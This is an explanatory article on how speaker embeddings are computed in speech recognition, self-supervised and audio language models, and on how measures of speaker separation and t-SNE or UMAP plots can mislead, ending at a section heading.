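# Speaker separation in speech model embeddings and what it shows about model behaviour

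## What is a speaker embedding, and what does it mean for speakers to be separated?

A speaker embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, computed from a recording by a neural network trained to tell speakers apart. When the network works well, recordings of the same person give vectors that are close together, and recordings of different people give vectors that are further apart. Separation is the degree to which this is true. Speaker recognition depends on separation. For example, a bank that checks telephone customers by voice can compare the vector from the current call with one it has on file. Researchers also measure separation in speech models that were not built to recognise people, but the meaning of the measurement is less obvious in those models.

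Suppose someone in a shared home tells a voice assistant about a worrying medical test and asks it to keep this private. Hours later, a voice asks about the test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *VoxPrivacy*, from scenes like this. In one tier, the assistant should use the asker's voice to decide whether to reply, answering the person who told the secret and refusing everyone else. The researchers argue that a separate voice check in front of the model would not be adequate, because it would either require every possible speaker to register beforehand or keep each user's history separate from the others'. In their view, the model itself has to work out who is speaking.

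Suppose an inspector plays the assistant recordings of everyone in the household, saves the vectors that its layers produce, and finds a clear cluster for each person. The clusters don't support the conclusion that the assistant will keep each person's secrets from the others. How the vectors are produced helps explain why.

### From a waveform to one vector

Digital speech is a sequence of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. Software cuts the sequence into short overlapping windows, called frames. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) uses 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart, so three seconds of speech give roughly 300 frames. A fixed formula turns each frame into a vector of 80 numbers that describe the shape of its sound spectrum. The network's first layers then transform these vectors and mix in information from neighbouring frames.

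At this stage a longer recording still has more vectors than a short one. Pooling removes the difference. Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018), in *X-Vectors*, take the frame vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$ and compute, for each coordinate, the mean and the standard deviation over the whole recording:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^2 - \mu^2}$$

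Their frame vectors have 1,500 coordinates, so every recording yields 3,000 numbers whatever its length, and a further layer reduces these to 512. The averaging has a cost. If the frame vectors came in a different order, the mean would be the same, which is why Wang, Qian and Yu (2025), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, describe plain averaging as discarding the order of events. (Not quite all of it, in this design: each frame vector already draws on a span of 15 frames, so very local order can survive.)

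ECAPA-TDNN replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. For each coordinate $c$ the network computes a weight $\alpha_{t,c}$ for every frame, the weights sum to one over the recording, and the mean becomes

$$\tilde{\mu}_c = \sum_{t} \alpha_{t,c}\, h_{t,c}$$

with a weighted standard deviation to match. Separate weights for each coordinate make sense because a speaker's vowels and consonants occur at different moments, and both may carry traces of who is talking. The final vector has 192 numbers.

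To compare two recordings, most of the work discussed here uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves both similarities the same because its direction doesn't change. Snyder and colleagues used a trained statistical comparison instead of the cosine, so a system's accuracy can depend on the scoring method as well as on the vectors.

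Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker. A system does this by checking whether the similarity between their embeddings passes a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent. Speaker identification compares one recording with many known speakers and picks the best match. The household assistant may need verification to confirm that the asker is the person who told the secret, or identification to work out which family member is talking.

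### Three kinds of model

**Speaker recognition networks.** The x-vector network of Snyder and colleagues is trained on speech chunks of about three seconds, each labelled with its speaker. Its last layer has one output per training speaker, and training adjusts the network until the right output scores highest. Engineers then discard the last two layers and use the 512 numbers from the first layer after pooling as the embedding. They discard the final outputs because these stand for particular people in the training set. According to *Robust Acoustic Domain Identification with its Application to Speaker Diarization* (2022), the purpose of the training is to produce embeddings that generalise to speakers outside that set.

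ECAPA-TDNN has the same overall design but a more elaborate network. It rescales the frame features using properties of the whole recording, combines the outputs of several layers before pooling, and is trained with a loss that enforces a margin between speakers. Its training data come from VoxCeleb, a pair of corpora cut from YouTube videos of celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that VoxCeleb1 has over 100,000 utterances from 1,251 speakers and VoxCeleb2 has over a million from 5,994.

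**Self-supervised speech models** learn from audio without transcripts, speaker names or any other labels. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first use a clustering algorithm to sort frames into 100 groups by their acoustic features, and the group numbers serve as makeshift labels. During training, the software blanks out stretches of ten frame vectors, about a fifth of a second, and the network predicts the group numbers of the missing frames from the surrounding speech. The researchers then cluster the vectors from a middle layer of the trained network into 500 groups and train again on the new labels. One of their two training sets is LibriSpeech, 960 hours of English audiobook recordings by volunteers.

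The smallest version of HuBERT has 12 main layers, and each produces a vector of 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio. These vectors are called representations, a broader term than speaker embedding that covers the output of any layer of a speech model, whether or not the model was trained to tell speakers apart. HuBERT has no designated layer for speaker embeddings, so a researcher studying speakers has to choose a layer and pool its vectors, often by averaging them. The choice of layer and the pooling method both affect the results.

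*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's prediction task but changes the input. It mixes noise or a second person's speech into some of the recordings, covering less than half of the main utterance, and the network still has to predict the labels of the main speaker's original speech. To do that, it has to follow one voice through the mixture. Training therefore rewards information about the speaker, even though the labels don't identify speakers.

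**Audio language models.** An audio language model takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, describe the text-answering type as a chain of three components. An encoder turns the waveform $X^{sp}$ into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converts these into the format of the language model's own word vectors, and the language model produces the next piece of text, $t'$, from the adapted speech together with any written prompt $X^{txt}$:

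$$H = \mathrm{Enc}(X^{sp}), \qquad t' = \mathrm{Seq}\big(\mathrm{Adp}^{sp}(H),\ \mathrm{Adp}^{txt}(X^{txt})\big)$$

The encoder can be HuBERT, WavLM or a speech recogniser. According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), which examines SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, designers often leave both the encoder and the language model frozen, so the adapter has to convert the encoder's output into input the language model can use.

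This design can carry information about the voice to the language model, whereas a pipeline that first transcribes the speech and passes on only the text loses the sound of the voice. But that information may not get through. Thebaud and colleagues point out that the training of these models mainly targets language and meaning, and an adapter could serve that purpose while removing the differences between voices. *TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats preserving speaker-distinguishing cues in the audio vectors and getting the language model to use those cues in its decisions as two separate engineering problems.

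### Speakers as points in a space

A speaker's centroid is the average of all the vectors from that speaker. Averaging reduces the effect of anything particular to a single recording, such as the sentence or a cough, and gives one point to represent the speaker. Desplanques and colleagues use averages of this kind to adjust each raw similarity score according to how similar the recordings are to the averages of other speakers.

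A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining a few chosen directions of a larger space. For example, a flat sheet of paper that passes through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace of a room. Researchers used subspaces to model speakers before neural speaker embeddings existed. Wang, Qian and Yu recount how joint factor analysis, an earlier statistical method, placed differences between speakers in one subspace and differences between recording channels in another. Its successor, the i-vector, merged the two into a single subspace of total variability. Measurement is needed to find out whether a modern network keeps its speaker information in a small, separate subspace.

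Principal component analysis is the usual way to find a small subspace that captures most of the spread in a cloud of points. It subtracts the average, finds the direction in which the points vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. It ignores labels, so when it is run on all the frame vectors of a speech model, the leading directions may reflect differences between vowels more than differences between speakers. Running it on speaker centroids instead gives directions that describe how the speakers' averages differ. If speakers overlap in a two-dimensional plot, that is weak evidence that they are not separated, because the plot may leave out the directions that distinguish them.

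A linear probe does use labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe as a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. For speakers, the linear version computes

$$p(\text{speaker} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is a representation, each row of $W$ produces the score for one speaker, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ while the speech model stays frozen, and the researcher then checks the accuracy on recordings that the probe has not had in training.

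A linear probe can miss differences between speakers that a more complex probe could find. Suppose one speaker's vectors sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and another's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two speakers, so a linear probe fails, but a classifier with a hidden layer can succeed. In *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, Wang and colleagues used a classifier with a single hidden layer for most of their tasks. However, *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a concern from earlier work that a more powerful probe may infer features that the original network never uses.

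### Separated, readable, used

The inspector could now make three claims about the assistant. The first is that its vectors separate the speakers, which is about distances. The second is that a classifier can identify the speaker from the vectors, which is about what an outside program can extract. The third is that the assistant uses the speaker's identity, meaning that its output would change if only the voice changed. Only the third claim bears directly on the medical secret.

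Speakers can be well separated on average and still be hard to identify from their embeddings. For example, a model might encode only whether a voice is high or low, giving the vector (1, 0) to fifty of a hundred speakers and (0, 1) to the other fifty. Two recordings of the same speaker then always have a cosine similarity of 1, while recordings of different speakers average just under 0.5, because 49 of the other 99 speakers share any given speaker's vector. The speakers are well separated by this measure because the gap is large. But even the best possible classifier can only narrow a recording down to fifty speakers, so it identifies the right one 2% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing at random.

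The reverse can also happen, where a linear probe identifies the speaker but cosine similarity does not separate speakers. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional embedding is 1 or −1 depending on which of two people is speaking, and the second is 10 or −10 depending on which of two sentences they say. A linear probe can identify the speaker without error from the first coordinate. But cosine similarity depends almost entirely on the sentence, so the same person saying different sentences scores −0.98, while different people saying the same sentence score 0.98. Someone who looked only at distances would wrongly conclude that the embeddings encode the sentence but not the speaker.

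A probe may also be able to read information from a model's internal state that doesn't affect the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example, which can be adapted to the assistant. Let $Z$ be 1 if the asker is the person who told the secret and 0 if not, and suppose that the assistant's last internal state is $Z$. A probe on that state can always tell whether the asker is that person. Suppose also that the assistant scores refusing as 0 and disclosing as $Z - 2$, and chooses the option with the higher score. Disclosing then scores −1 or −2, so the assistant always refuses, even when the asker is the person who told the secret.

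In this example, the speaker does change the score for disclosing. The final answer stays the same only because the assistant always takes the higher-scoring option. If it sampled its answer using the usual softmax probabilities, it would disclose to the owner about 27% of the time and to a stranger about 12%. So anyone who claims that a model uses the speaker has to specify whether they mean the scores or the final answer, and how the model gets from one to the other.

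Real networks can also contain information that they don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses speaker identity as an example and notes that a high decoding score shows that the information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation. The distinction between availability and causal use is well established, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes, but it is easy to forget when looking at a cluster plot.

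Showing that a model uses speaker information requires an intervention. One kind changes the input, as in VoxPrivacy, where Wang and colleagues pair each secret with a question from its owner and a question from somebody else. Another kind, ablation, removes a direction or component from the representation, and the experimenter checks whether the output changes. Swapping the voice tests the assistant as a whole but doesn't show which property of the voice made the difference. For example, an assistant that reveals secrets to anyone with a low voice would pass whenever the stranger had a high one.

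## How is separation measured, and when do the measures disagree?

Researchers have several ways to put a number on separation, and the numbers can disagree about which of two models separates speakers better. Suppose the inspector tries two models on eight pairs of recordings, four from the same speaker and four from different speakers, and gets these cosine similarities:

| | Same speaker | Different speakers |
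|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 |

### Measures that use pairs

The simplest measure is the gap between the average same-speaker cosine and the average different-speaker cosine:

$$\Delta = \bar{c}_{\text{same}} - \bar{c}_{\text{diff}}$$

The gap is 0.935 − 0.895 = 0.04 for model A and 0.625 − 0.1 = 0.525 for model B, which is about thirteen times as large. But a threshold of 0.915 sorts all eight of A's pairs correctly, and no threshold does that for B, because one of its same-speaker pairs scores 0.3 and one of its different-speaker pairs scores 0.4. The gap doesn't measure how widely the scores scatter around their averages.

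D-prime, a measure from signal detection theory, divides the gap by the typical scatter:

$$d' = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{same}} - \bar{c}_{\text{diff}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\text{same}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{diff}}^2\right)}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{same}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{diff}}$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of cosines. Both are about 0.011 for A, which gives a d-prime of about 3.6. For B they are about 0.24 and 0.19, which gives a d-prime of about 2.4, so A now ranks ahead of B.

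D-prime depends only on averages and standard deviations, so it does not reflect the shape of the distributions. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d-prime of 3.6 would imply an equal error rate of about 4%, and 2.4 would imply about 11%. The measured rates for these eight pairs are 0% and 25%.

To calculate the equal error rate, let $\text{FA}(\tau)$ be the share of different-speaker pairs that score at or above a threshold $\tau$ (false acceptances), and $\text{FR}(\tau)$ the share of same-speaker pairs that score below it (false rejections). Then

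$$\text{EER} = \text{FA}(\tau^*) = \text{FR}(\tau^*)$$

where $\tau^*$ is the threshold at which the two shares are equal. For B, a threshold of 0.35 wrongly accepts one different-speaker pair in four and wrongly rejects one same-speaker pair in four. With so few pairs the convention matters too. Some software interpolates between the best thresholds and would report 12.5% for B.

The equal error rate depends only on the order of the scores. A would still have an error rate of zero if its lowest same-speaker cosine exceeded its highest different-speaker cosine by only a millionth. The threshold is also chosen after the labels are known, which a working system can't do. If the inspector applied B's threshold of 0.35 to A, they would accept all eight pairs, including the four from different speakers.

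### Measures that use the whole set of vectors

Other measures start from the vectors instead of a list of pairs. Let speaker $s$ have $n_s$ recordings with vectors $x_{s,i}$ and centroid $m_s$, and let $m$ be the average of all the vectors. The ratio of between-speaker to within-speaker variance is

$$R = \frac{\sum_s n_s \lVert m_s - m \rVert^2}{\sum_s \sum_i \lVert x_{s,i} - m_s \rVert^2}$$

The numerator grows as the centroids spread out, and the denominator shrinks as each speaker's recordings draw together.

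$R$ adds up the spread of all the centroids, so it does not measure whether particular speakers overlap. The model described earlier gives (1, 0) to fifty speakers with high voices and (0, 1) to fifty with low ones. Each speaker's recordings coincide, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Yet the equal error rate is about 33% if the system breaks ties at random.

The ratio also depends on the number of recordings per speaker. Vectors that contain no speaker information give a ratio of about 1 with two recordings per speaker, but only about 0.11 with ten. This happens because averages of a few random points differ more by chance than averages of many. The Calinski-Harabasz index corrects for this by multiplying $R$ by $(N-S)/(S-1)$, where $N$ is the total number of recordings and $S$ the number of speakers, so these vectors score about 1 in both cases.

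The silhouette score compares each recording with its own speaker and with the nearest other speaker. For recording $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other recordings of the same speaker. Let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the recordings of another speaker, for whichever speaker makes this smallest. The score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

and the average over all recordings runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the speakers form tight, distant groups, and a negative score means that recordings tend to lie closer to somebody else's group than to their own. In the model with two kinds of voice, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, which software usually records as a score of 0, so here the silhouette exposes an overlap that the variance ratio misses.

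The silhouette doesn't test whether a single distance threshold works for every speaker. Take three speakers with two recordings each, as points on a line: the first speaker's are at 0 and 1, the second's at 5 and 6, and the third's at 100 and 108. Every recording is much closer to its partner than to any other speaker's recordings, and the average silhouette is 0.84. But a verification system needs one threshold for all three speakers. A threshold loose enough to match the third speaker's recordings, which are 8 apart, would also match the first speaker's recordings to the second's, which are only 4 to 6 apart. The equal error rate is therefore one in three. These vectors would work well for a household assistant that only has to pick the closest family member, but badly for one that has to reject strangers.

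### Why a cosine of 0.9 means different things in different models

In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025), the researchers warn that raw similarity scores are hard to interpret because their range varies between speaker models. One common reason is an offset that all the vectors share. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a fixed part $m$, the same for all recordings, and a varying part, $u$ for one recording and $v$ for another. If the varying parts all have length $r$ and lie at right angles to $m$, which has length $M$, then

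$$\cos(m+u,\, m+v) = \frac{M^2 + r^2\cos(u,v)}{M^2 + r^2}$$

When the offset is three times as long as the varying part, this becomes $0.9 + 0.1\cos(u,v)$, so every cosine lies between 0.8 and 1, however different the voices are. The table shows the effect of removing such an offset from model A or adding one to model B.

| | Same speaker | Different speakers | Gap | d-prime | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
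| A | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 0% |
| A, offset removed | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0% |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | 0.525 | 2.4 | 25% |
| B, offset added | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.0525 | 2.4 | 25% |

The gap changes tenfold even though the speakers are the same. D-prime and the equal error rate don't change, because the offset shifts and shrinks all the cosines in the same way.

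A high average cosine mainly indicates that the mean of a set of vectors is offset from zero, although researchers often describe such a set as anisotropic, meaning that it favours some directions over others. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that penalising the average cosine during language model training changed the mean of the vectors but not how evenly they spread across directions. Effective dimensionality measures that evenness as the number of equally used directions that would give the observed spread.

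Researchers usually correct for an offset by subtracting the average vector before computing cosines. In real data, the varying parts differ in length, so subtraction can change the order of the scores as well as their range. Suppose the offset has length 3. Recordings of two different speakers, with varying parts of length 0.5 at right angles to each other, have a cosine of 0.97. Two recordings of one speaker, with varying parts of length 2 and a cosine of 0.8 between those parts, have a cosine of 0.94. Subtracting the offset changes these scores to 0 and 0.8, so the same-speaker pair correctly scores higher.

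Subtracting the mean doesn't produce an absolute scale, though, because the mean depends on which speakers are in the set. With two speakers and equal numbers of recordings, the mean is exactly halfway between their centroids, so after subtraction the centroids point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1, however alike the voices are. With ten equally distinct speakers, the cosine between any two centroids is −0.11. An inspector who tests one model on two speakers and another on ten therefore can't compare their cosines, even after subtracting the mean from both.

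Euclidean distances, by contrast, don't change when the same vector is subtracted from every point. The variance ratio doesn't change either, nor does a silhouette score computed from those distances.

"Normalisation" can mean several operations with different effects. Dividing each vector by its length changes Euclidean distances but not cosine similarities. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes both, because it gives more weight to coordinates that varied little. In *Phone and Speaker Spatial Organization in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2023) subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Samples then clustered slightly better by speaker and slightly worse by phone (a speech sound such as a vowel). Preprocessing can therefore increase measured speaker separation relative to phone separation without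 any change to the model.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that training may leave the scale of each coordinate undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of both items and dividing the user's first coordinate by three leaves both predictions unchanged, but raises the cosine between the items to 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead would give a cosine of −0.8.

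In matrix form, the model approximates the data $X$ by $XAB^\top$, and for any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal

$$(AD)(D^{-1}B^\top) = AB^\top$$

so $D$ cancels from the predictions but not from the cosines. Steck and colleagues show that the problem depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers small during training. When the penalty applies to the product $AB^\top$, any $D$ is equally good. In one case they can choose $D$ so that every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. When the penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, training fixes the scale, though it remains an open question whether that scale gives the most meaningful similarities.

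They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Different permissible rescalings greatly changed which items looked alike. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers may have different penalties.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training rather than to cosine similarity. If training forces every vector to have length one, the coordinates generally can't be rescaled, because that would change the lengths. The squared Euclidean distance between such vectors is exactly $2(1 - \cos)$, so both measures rank neighbours identically. Bouhsine concedes that normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the accidental scaling has already affected their directions.

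The proof wrongly assumes that a rescaled vector can keep its length only if its rescaled coordinates are all zero. Growth in one coordinate can offset shrinkage in another. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length one. Multiplying the squares of their first coordinates by 1.5 and the squares of their second by 0.5 keeps both lengths at one but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. For every vector in a dataset to keep its length this way, all of them must satisfy the same equation. That is very unlikely for thousands of varied recordings, so Bouhsine's practical conclusion still holds.

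Cosine similarity is therefore more reliable in some speech models than in others. Bouhsine names losses that enforce a margin between angles as a safe case, and ECAPA-TDNN is trained with a loss of this type. The middle layers of HuBERT have no such constraint, so a low cosine there between two recordings of the same speaker may reflect the scale of the coordinates more than the amount of speaker information in the layer. In the earlier example of two people saying two sentences, multiplying the speaker coordinate by 100 would raise the same-speaker cosine from −0.98 to 0.98.

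A measured error rate is still valid under these conditions. If cosine scoring gives an equal error rate of 5% on a labelled set, that is how well it works on that set, whatever the origin of the scale. Another scoring method might still do better on the same set.

### Recording length and the choice of pairs

Differences in the recordings can also make scores incomparable. Carbonneau and colleagues tested seven speaker embedding systems on 42 English speakers, 24 of them non-native. In a control test, they randomly divided one speaker's recordings into two groups and measured how well each system could tell the groups apart. Since both groups came from the same speaker, the equal error rate should have been 50%, and the systems averaged 50% or 51%. The researchers then put the speaker's shorter recordings in one group and the longer ones in the other. The equal error rate fell to between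 30% and 39%, so all seven systems were partly separating recordings by length. A comparison of two models therefore needs the same recordings for both, and matching lengths in the same-speaker and different-speaker pairs.

The choice of test pairs can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Model B's different-speaker pair with a cosine of 0.4 might be two sisters, for example. Without that pair, a threshold of 0.2 would sort the other seven correctly, and B's equal error rate would fall from 25% to zero. A test set is much easier if most of its different-speaker pairs combine a man with a woman than if it matches speakers by sex, age and accent. Same-speaker pairs are easier when both clips come from a single recording than when they come from different days, because the clips share a microphone and a room.

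### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a plot

Many papers plot separation with one dot per recording and one colour per speaker. The usual tools are t-SNE and UMAP, which turn vectors with hundreds of coordinates into points on a plane. Both move the points around until near neighbours in the original space are near each other on the plot, whereas principal component analysis projects all the vectors onto fixed directions.

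T-SNE begins by converting distances into neighbour probabilities. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) set out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, the probability that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The program chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, which is known as the perplexity. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives a single value $p_{ij}$ for each pair. The program then gives every point a position $y_i$ on the page and defines a matching set of similarities there:

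$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the points step by step to reduce $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum is large when close neighbours end up far apart on the page, but changes much less when distant points end up close together.

UMAP works in a similar way. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted network, then arranges the points on the page so that the network there matches the original as closely as possible (*Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*).

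Because of these steps, the size of a cluster says little about how much a speaker's recordings vary. $\sigma_i$ adapts to the crowding around each point, so a speaker whose recordings are nearly identical can take up about as much of the plot as one whose recordings vary widely. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that both tools are known to lose differences in density and exaggerate differences between clusters.

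The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. If the same constant is added to every squared distance in the original data, the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because $\sigma_i$ adjusts. Two models therefore have interchangeable t-SNE plots if one gives every same-speaker pair a cosine of 0.9 and every different-speaker pair a cosine of 0, and the other gives them 0.009 and 0.

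Bergam and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set of vectors divided into clusters, and any fraction, however small, there is another set that has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but only that fraction of the original's silhouette score. They built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances. The equal error rate used in speaker verification also depends only on order, so it would be the same for both sets, just as it is zero for both models in the last paragraph. The plot misleads readers about how large the separation is, and so about how much noise would destroy it.

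### When the clusters themselves are false

A plot can also show clusters that don't exist. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points whose distances from one another differed by about 1% and produced very different t-SNE plots by making tiny changes to those distances. Points in high-dimensional data are often close to equally far apart.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, traced two kinds of false cluster to sudden jumps in where t-SNE places a point. They drew 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds and ran t-SNE with perplexities of 5 and 50. It separated the clouds, so points that could have belonged to either appeared to belong clearly to one. With a perplexity of 5, it also broke the data into many small, meaningless groups.

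To see why, they added a point and moved it in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. In the t-SNE plot, the point jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way. A t-SNE plot may therefore hide that a speaker's voice lies between two others in a speech model, by placing each recording on one side or the other.

Liu and colleagues found that unfamiliar data can disappear in the same way. They plotted an image classifier's features, including those for pictures of textures, which the classifier had never seen in training. Some of the textures landed inside tidy clusters of deer, trucks and cars. They designed a score that measures how far a point jumps in the plot when its original vector changes moderately. The score could help find the misplaced textures, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

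A t-SNE plot can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one more point at the average of the others, the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so t-SNE placed them around it. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, although several could still change the shape of its clusters.

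### The dispute over whether to use such plots

The sharpest argument about these plots has been in cell biology, where researchers use them to show cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after plotting. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two sets are the same and 1 when they share nothing, was above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours stayed the same. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within groups of cells grew by a factor of 4 to 200. They concluded that the plots do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

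One program can force data into any chosen outline, including an elephant, and the elephant preserved distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but argued that it tests the wrong property. They measured the share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot that were of its own type. In all three datasets, this share was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for the elephant and for a two-dimensional principal component plot.

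The two sides agree that the plots distort distances and shouldn't be used for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues also found that fewer than 40% of a cell's original neighbours remained its neighbours in the plots. They say the plots replace many of the lost neighbours with other cells of the same type.

Lause and colleagues report that the silhouette score was much higher in the plot than in the original data. They suggest that distances become less informative in high dimensions, so there is little reason to preserve the original ones. The theorem of Bergam and colleagues supports a different interpretation, that the plot exaggerates the separation, since it shows that t-SNE can turn an arbitrarily weak separation into a perfect one. Both interpretations may be right, for different datasets. For measuring a speech model, however, the second is decisive, because a silhouette score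 computed from a plot describes only the plot. The score needs to be computed from the original vectors.

Later guidance mostly supports using the plots with care. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) recommends them for finding errors, communicating results and suggesting hypotheses, which then need separate tests. The review's 21 authors include Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a tool that arranges data analyses on a UMAP map, treats closeness between neighbours and cluster membership as reliable, large distances as meaning only "unrelated", and absolute position as meaningless. Treating cluster membership as reliable is hard to reconcile with the false clusters that Liu and colleagues produced.

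For speech, a plot is most useful for catching mistakes. A recording with the wrong speaker label may appear as a stray dot inside another speaker's cluster, and a duplicated file may appear as two dots on the same spot. Colouring the same plot several ways is especially informative. Riera and colleagues plotted vowels from 12 speakers in the last layer of DeCoAR2, a self-supervised speech model, and coloured the points by speaker, sex, source dataset and vowel. Points from the same speaker clustered, but so did points of the same sex and from the same dataset. Someone who saw only the plot coloured by speaker could have attributed to speaker differences some separation that came from the recording conditions.

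A cluster that appears in a plot may not exist in the model. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Wang and Plumbley, 2026) makes this point about an earlier plot in which each cluster seemed to match one speaker, and applies hierarchical clustering to the original vectors instead.

### What a report of separation needs to state

Readers can't interpret a separation score unless they know which vectors it describes. A paper should therefore name the model, layer and pooling method, and say whether the researchers subtracted a mean or rescaled the coordinates. If they subtracted a mean, the paper should say which recordings they computed it from, and these should preferably be of people outside the test. The paper should also name the distance or similarity measure.

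A report should describe the pairs in as much detail as the vectors. It should give the number of speakers, the number of recordings from each, the length of the recordings, and whether same-speaker pairs come from different sessions. It should also say how closely different-speaker pairs match in sex, language and recording conditions. Comparisons between two models should use the same pairs for both.

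One number is rarely enough because each measure leaves something out. An equal error rate, reported with the full distributions of same-speaker and different-speaker scores, shows both how well the scores rank same-speaker pairs above different-speaker pairs and how far apart the two groups are. A claim about a working system also requires the error rates at a threshold chosen on other data. A report that includes a t-SNE or UMAP plot should state the perplexity or number of neighbours, show more than one setting, and compute all scores from the original vectors.

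The uncertainty in a score should reflect the number of speakers. A test with 100 speakers and ten recordings each yields 4,500 same-speaker pairs and 495,000 different-speaker pairs, but one unusual voice affects 45 of the same-speaker pairs and 9,900 of the others. Treating every pair as independent therefore overstates the precision. Redrawing the set of speakers at random many times and recalculating the score each time gives a more realistic range. As a further check, the speaker labels can be shuffled. The equal error rate should then be close to 50%, and if it isn't, the test has a fault.

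## What besides the speaker's identity moves embeddings apart?

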